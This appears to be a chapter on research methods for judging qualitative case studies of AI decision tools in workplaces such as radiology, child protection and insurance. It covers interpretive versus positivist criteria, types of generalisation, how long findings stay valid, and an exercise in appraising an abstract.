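Some causal claims need an experiment. Radiologists might tell an interviewer that patients lose confidence in a doctor who plays down an AI warning. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, tested this by asking 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung scan and randomly varying what the radiologist and the AI recommended. On a six-point scale, participants' agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.01 when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, and 4.55 when both recommended the same thing. Agreement was not lower when the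 radiologist recommended more testing than the AI.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the disagreement lowered the ratings, at least among people imagining a scan. The experiment doesn't show whether radiologists order unnecessary tests to avoid the reaction. A case study could investigate that by comparing radiologists' comments about patients with their actions after overruling a tool.

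### Klein and Myers's seven principles

By the 1990s, reviewers had accepted standards for positivist case studies but not for interpretive ones. *A Set of Principles for Conducting and Evaluating Interpretive Field Studies* (Klein and Myers, 1999) proposed seven principles, drawn mainly from anthropology and hermeneutics. Each principle below is followed by a question a reviewer could ask about a study of a decision model.

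1. The hermeneutic circle: people understand a whole through its parts, and the parts through the whole. "They are playing football" means one thing beside a pitch and another in a meeting where people keep kicking an awkward issue around. Klein and Myers treat this principle as the basis of the other six. *Which remark or event fits the explanation worst, and what did the researcher do about it?*
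2. Contextualisation: the researcher explains how the present situation came about. In one of Klein and Myers's examples, Fiat radically reorganised work at a new car factory, but its older ideas about mass production still had a strong influence. *How did staff make these decisions before the model arrived, and why did the organisation want it?*
3. Interaction between researchers and subjects: data do not lie around "like rocks on the seashore". The researcher and the participants produce them together, and participants may adopt the researcher's ideas. *Did caseworkers start talking about "trust" before the researcher did?*
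4. Abstraction and generalisation: the researcher connects details to general concepts in steps that readers can follow. In a Norwegian project on electronic prescriptions, pharmacies defined the codes for drugs without considering what GPs needed. The researchers used this to show how a technical detail can serve one group's interests. *Which observations support each concept, and would another concept fit them equally well?*
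5. Dialogical reasoning: the researcher states what they expected and how the evidence changed it. A study of American criminal courts began with the idea of impartial judges finding the truth through debate. It ended by comparing the court to a clubhouse, whose judges and lawyers shared an interest in getting through cases quickly. *What did the researcher expect, and what changed their mind?*
6. Multiple interpretations: the researcher looks for conflicting accounts and the reasons for them. Klein and Myers criticise a study of air traffic control for dismissing too easily the possibility that controllers disagreed about what a new system should do. *Who rejects the main account, and why?*
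7. Suspicion: the researcher looks for interests and power behind what people say. When city planners had no money to obtain the data they needed, they joked that this was "a minor detail". Klein and Myers accept that some interpretive researchers will choose not to follow this principle. *Who benefits if readers believe that staff, and not the model, make the final decision?*

Klein and Myers applied the principles to three published studies they considered very good. All three were weakest on interaction, because they revealed little about how the researchers had affected the participants. Myers had written one of the three, about a failed payroll system in New Zealand, and he and Klein judged it the worst on this point. None of the three described how the researchers' theoretical ideas had changed during the work.

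Reviewers should not treat Klein and Myers's principles as a checklist, and Klein and Myers also warn against picking only the convenient ones. A more serious problem is that Klein and Myers would let a researcher stop when the pieces of the puzzle fit together "at least in the researcher's mind". The pieces can also fit a wrong explanation, so a reviewer should also ask what the researcher did to find evidence against the preferred explanation.

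### Where positivist criteria conflict with them

Positivist reviewers commonly judge case studies by four criteria, which Yin helped to popularise. Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures the intended concept. If a researcher measures trust by counting overrides, a caseworker who distrusts a score but follows it to avoid the paperwork will count as trusting it. Internal validity concerns whether the proposed cause produced the effect, and external validity concerns where else the finding holds. A study is reliable if another researcher who followed the same procedures in the same case would reach the same results.

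These criteria suit claims about what people did, why they did it and whether others do it too. They are less helpful for judging claims about what an action meant to someone, where they can conflict with Klein and Myers's principles.

Reliability is one standard on which positivists and interpretivists disagree. A loan officer might complain about the bank's model to a young researcher but defend it to a former bank manager. A positivist would call the interview unreliable, while an interpretivist could use the difference to learn what the officer thinks is safe to say to each of them, provided the study reports who asked the questions.

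According to *Towards Mindful Case Study Research in IS*, positivists combine multiple sources to arrive at a single explanation, while interpretivists use them to discover how people's views differ. Seeking a single explanation makes sense when there is a fact to establish, such as whether managers use override counts in appraisals. But a study that kept only the managers' view of a model, because more documents supported it, would leave out the disagreement it should explain.

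Preconceptions are also disputed. Klein and Myers write that positivists treat them as a source of bias, whereas in hermeneutics they are necessary for any understanding to begin. Both sides could still ask researchers to write down their preconceptions before fieldwork.

In *A Reviewer's Guide to Qualitative Rigor*, Nowell and Albrecht (2018) try to reduce such conflicts in public management, where a colleague of theirs asks students whether their dissertations will be "empirical or qualitative". They think reviewers should pay less attention to whether the data are words or numbers, and more to whether the study is inductive or deductive. A small, unrepresentative sample is a serious fault in a study that tests a general proposition, but not in one meant to discover how something works. They also argue that researchers with different philosophical stances can use many of the same practices,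 including reflexivity.

They write from a largely positivist position, and some interpretivists would not accept the compromise. A reviewer usually need only match the criterion to the claim. For example, a reviewer should check whether the claim that caseworkers overrode 30 scores in 100 is reliable, and use Klein and Myers's questions to assess the claim that caseworkers felt responsible for correcting the past.

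### Generalise to what?

According to Klein and Myers, Walsham identifies four kinds of generalisation from interpretive case studies: concepts, theory, specific implications and rich insight. The studies described earlier include an example of each.

- Concepts: "artificial certainty", from the comparison of two planning organisations, gives readers a name for the illusion that a complex future is knowable. The definition has to be clear enough for them to tell when it doesn't apply.
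- Theory: the Urbanside study suggests that professionals use a tool's results more when they can relate them to their own knowledge. This needs a mechanism and the conditions under which it works.
- Specific implications: the NHS study suggests that a group of hospitals buying a tool together should settle early who can sign the contracts. The advice applies where purchasing works in a similar way.
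- Rich insight: at Main Finance, the same software made some consultants feel demoted and others promoted. This shows other banks what can happen, without predicting that it will.

In 2003, the information systems researchers Allen Lee and Richard Baskerville objected to judging all generalisations by the standards of a sample survey. In statistical generalisation, a researcher uses a sample to draw a conclusion about the population it came from. If caseworkers at one agency overrode 30 of 100 randomly chosen high scores, the share for all high scores at that agency in the same period probably lies between about 21 and 39 per cent. Checking another 900 scores would narrow the range but wouldn't show how often caseworkers override high scores in another county. In theoretical generalisation, a researcher moves from observations to an explanation, for example, that caseworkers discount scores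 based on old records.

Lee and Baskerville concluded that a theory developed from one case cannot be generalised to a new setting until someone has tested it there. They relied on the philosopher David Hume's argument that no number of past observations can logically justify a conclusion about unobserved cases.

Tsang and Williams (2012), in *Generalization and induction*, reply that anyone who takes Hume's argument this far would have to give up all science, including surveys. They add that a theory by definition goes beyond the data it came from, and that trying it in a new setting is a test of it, not a generalisation. They also point out that forming a concept is not an inference, because a concept is neither true nor false. A researcher who coins the term "inherited risk" has found a way to describe some families but has not yet shown anything about other agencies.

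Tsang and Williams are right that a theory can apply to places nobody has studied. Lee and Baskerville's caution is still useful to a hospital director, who needs to know whether anyone has tested the theory in a hospital like theirs.

When researchers write that their findings may or may not generalise, Tsang and Williams want them to say what the findings might generalise to. They distinguish five types of generalisation, which the table applies to interviews with 12 caseworkers at the invented agency.

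| Type of generalisation | Question |
|---|---|
| Theoretical | What explanation do the interviews suggest? |
| Within a population | Do the agency's other caseworkers think the same? |
| Across populations | Do caseworkers at a similar agency nearby? |
| Contextual | Do caseworkers in another country, or nurses who use a risk score? |
| Temporal | Will it still be true next year? |

### When theoretical generalisation comes too cheaply

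In an extract on the website BetterEvaluation, Yin describes two steps for generalising from a case study. Researchers first show how their findings bear on a theory, then apply that theory to similar situations where comparable events might occur. A researcher who has studied one hospital may answer complaints about the sample by saying that the findings "generalise to theory", then advise all hospitals. Without the second step, the researcher hasn't explained why the findings should matter to anyone else.

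A useful check is whether the theory could turn out to be wrong somewhere. Almost any result would fit "AI transforms professional work", but a study of another department could disprove the claim that "radiologists with less than three minutes per scan will dismiss most of a tool's marks". Nowell and Albrecht say an inductive finding should be a plausible explanation of an outcome in similar circumstances elsewhere, though not necessarily the only one.

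The choice of case also affects how widely a theory can be applied. Bennett writes that the best basis for extending a theory is a case where rival explanations strongly predict one outcome, the theory weakly predicts the opposite, and the theory proves right. For the theory about time pressure, this could be a department where radiologists have good reason to check the tool's marks, because they like the tool, have detailed images to compare the marks with and need help with the task it performs. If they still ignored the marks whenever the queue was long, time would look important in many other departments too. The breast radiologists at Urbanside were a much easier test for the theory, because they were short of time and also had little use for the marks.

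### From one site to eleven problems

Reinmund and colleagues show one way to extend a case study beyond a single site. They identified several problems during fieldwork on the English fall-prevention tool between December 2022 and May 2023, then refined them through a review of 22 other studies and workshops with practitioners. They grouped the final 11 problems by whether they arise when staff gather data, interpret the output, act on it, or throughout.

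The review broadened the list considerably. In one study, a hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test, so the results no longer matched those its warning system was designed for. In another, rooms that were not dark enough spoiled the eye photographs that a screening tool analysed. At the fall-prevention site, people used the factors behind a risk score as a guide to which services a person needed, although services could not change many of these factors.

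In Walsham's terms, this is mainly a generalisation of concepts. Someone at another hospital can use the list to check for these problems, and the examples show that they occur in more than one organisation.

The three sources are less independent than they seem, however. The 22 studies include two of the team's earlier papers on the same site, and the team uses the Urbanside study as its example of users' limited understanding of a tool. Citing both Urbanside and this list as evidence for that problem would count some of the same evidence twice. The workshops also tested how the problems were arranged more than whether they existed, because participants sorted them by when each was most likely to arise. The workshops did add some new evidence, such as one participant's account of a conflict over eye doctors' right to disagree with a tool.

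Reinmund and colleagues also suggest three ways the problems develop. Managers may set a model's target before considering what frontline staff need, technical limits may conflict with the work, or users may depart from what the designers planned. They call these explanations provisional, and explaining how the problems develop requires stronger evidence than listing them. A researcher could test the first explanation by looking for organisations where managers chose the target without consulting staff and no mismatch followed.

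### Which radiology concepts travelled?

Researchers elsewhere have since found behaviour like the "AI interrogation practices" that Lebovitz and colleagues described at Urbanside, but their evidence varies in strength.

In *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) report 18 months of fieldwork on radiology in French hospitals and cancer screening centres. They argue that radiologists have to do extra, often invisible work to decide whether an automatic detection is right, using information about the patient that the software lacks. The study supports the idea that checking a tool is skilled work. It is weak evidence about change over time, because the fieldwork took place in 2019 and 2020, around the same time as at Urbanside. The researchers also observed only some of the tools' users at work and relied on interviews with others.

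Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described a routine much like that of Urbanside's lung specialists. They read the chest X-ray, formed a preliminary diagnosis, consulted the AI and then looked at the X-ray again. One said of an unexpected mark, "I'll investigate that spot further." This might suggest that people can interrogate a tool without especially rich images, since a chest X-ray contains far less detail than a CT scan. But these are accounts of good practice, and Urbanside's breast radiologists might have given similar ones. Confirming that radiologists follow the routine would require observing them at work, including when they are busy.

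*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about brain-haemorrhage software, supports the more practical finding that checking the software's results takes time. A third of the 65 respondents thought that time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, and only about one in ten said it helped them read scans faster. They were also much more willing to trust the software when its result matched their own reading. This may mean that the tool changes few diagnoses, though a survey can't establish that.

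In the largest of these studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who engaged moderately with the tool agreed with it most, and those who engaged a little or a lot agreed with it less. At Urbanside, engagement meant combining the tool's results with one's own knowledge, so the two studies may not measure the same thing. Even so, the later study is a reason not to assume that people who engage more with a tool will agree with it more.

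Findings can also change as people repeat them. A review of qualitative research, *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, correctly reports that only the lung radiologists at Urbanside engaged with their tool. But its summary also says that explainability is necessary for engagement. The lung tool gave no explanations, so the Urbanside study is evidence against that claim. Anyone who wants to know whether a concept has carried over to other work should check the original study rather than a one-line summary.

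### How long a finding lasts

According to Tsang and Williams, researchers discuss temporal generalisation less than any other type. Their example is a ten-year-old study of attitudes to online shopping, which would now be out of date even though the change since then was gradual. A study of AI tools can become out of date within a few months.

In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, radiologists initially rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Two researchers, one visiting in the first months and the other in the second year, could both have reported the rejection rate accurately and left readers with very different impressions. The fall might mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had stopped checking. Follow-up scans offer only a partial guide. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had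 not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54 per cent of the scans that followed within 30 days. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some clots, and patients who have a second scan are not a random group.

One remedy is to spread out the fieldwork, which can reveal changes that people would later forget. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of an AI tool for planning radiation treatment, researchers held eight interviews in months 2 and 3, ten in months 5 to 7 and six in months 10 and 11. Comparing rounds works best if each includes people in similar jobs. If most interviewees were doctors in the first round and physicists in the last, a change in the answers might only reflect the change in who was interviewed.

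Some findings last longer than others. An override rate may go out of date as soon as a supplier retrains the model or a manager moves the cut-off. A description of how people respond to a particular screen lasts until the screen changes. Findings about accountability can hold across several versions of a model, because a caseworker who needs a signature to disagree with a score will still need one if the score comes from a different supplier. Concepts and mechanisms can last longest. CT scanners have changed greatly since the 1980s, but researchers still use Barley's idea that the same machine can lead to different ways of organising work.

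A concept can last for decades because it is too vague for any evidence to count against it, so durability does not prove that it is true. It is better to state what the finding depends on. The interrogation that Lebovitz and colleagues observed depended on radiologists forming their own view before they saw the tool's result. If new software writes a draft report before anyone opens the scan, the radiologist may have no earlier view to compare with the draft. Researchers would then need to check whether the concept still applies, even in the same department with the same staff.

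Tsang and Williams also note that a study can become outdated when managers act on its findings. If the child-protection agency reads that overrides get signed when caseworkers give "history" as the reason, it may remove that reason from the form, and caseworkers will probably find another word.

### What a study has to report

Readers can judge how widely a finding applies only if the researcher describes the case in enough detail. Besides the model's version and the details of access, readers need to know the dates of the fieldwork, who could override the model, how many people in each role took part, and what changed during the study. A description such as "We interviewed 40 stakeholders in a large hospital" leaves out nearly all of this.

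The researcher should link each main claim to its evidence and include the cases that fit the claim worst. Confidentiality often prevents the researcher from publishing transcripts or naming the organisation, but the interview guide, the definitions of the codes and a table showing which kinds of evidence support each claim are usually safe to publish. A colleague bound by the same confidentiality agreement could compare a few claims with the original notes, and the article could report any disagreements between the colleague and the researcher.

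### Appraising an abstract

A reader could question almost every phrase in this invented one-sentence abstract: "Twelve interviews with managers at one insurer show that the model improved claims decisions."

| Phrase | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|
| "Twelve interviews" | When did they take place, and who chose the interviewees? A dozen interviews can easily miss an uncommon view. |
| "with managers" | Did any of them buy the model, or depend on its success for a bonus? What would claims handlers and customers say? |
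| "at one insurer" | Why this one? One site is enough for a case study, but a company with a failing model might have refused access. |
| "show that" | How could interviews alone show this? They are evidence of what managers think. |
| "the model" | Which version, and what does it produce? Can handlers depart from it? |
| "improved" | Compared with what, by what measure and for whom? Faster refusals may please the insurer and harm customers with valid claims. |
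| "claims decisions" | All claims, or only simple ones such as broken windscreens? |

The interviews might support a more modest claim: "In interviews in March 2026, twelve managers at one insurer said that its claims model had made decisions faster and more consistent." To support the original claim, the researcher would need a comparison. The insurer could randomly choose the claims for which handlers see the model's output, and independent assessors could then review a sample of decisions without knowing which ones involved the model. Counting successful appeals would be cheaper but less convincing, because the number could also fall if customers gave up appealing.

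The twelve interviews could still produce a more interesting article than the one the abstract describes. If the researcher asked every manager what counted as a better decision, and all twelve talked about speed and cost without mentioning customers whose valid claims the company had refused, their answers would show how management judged the model. The researcher could then ask the claims handlers whether they judged it the same way.
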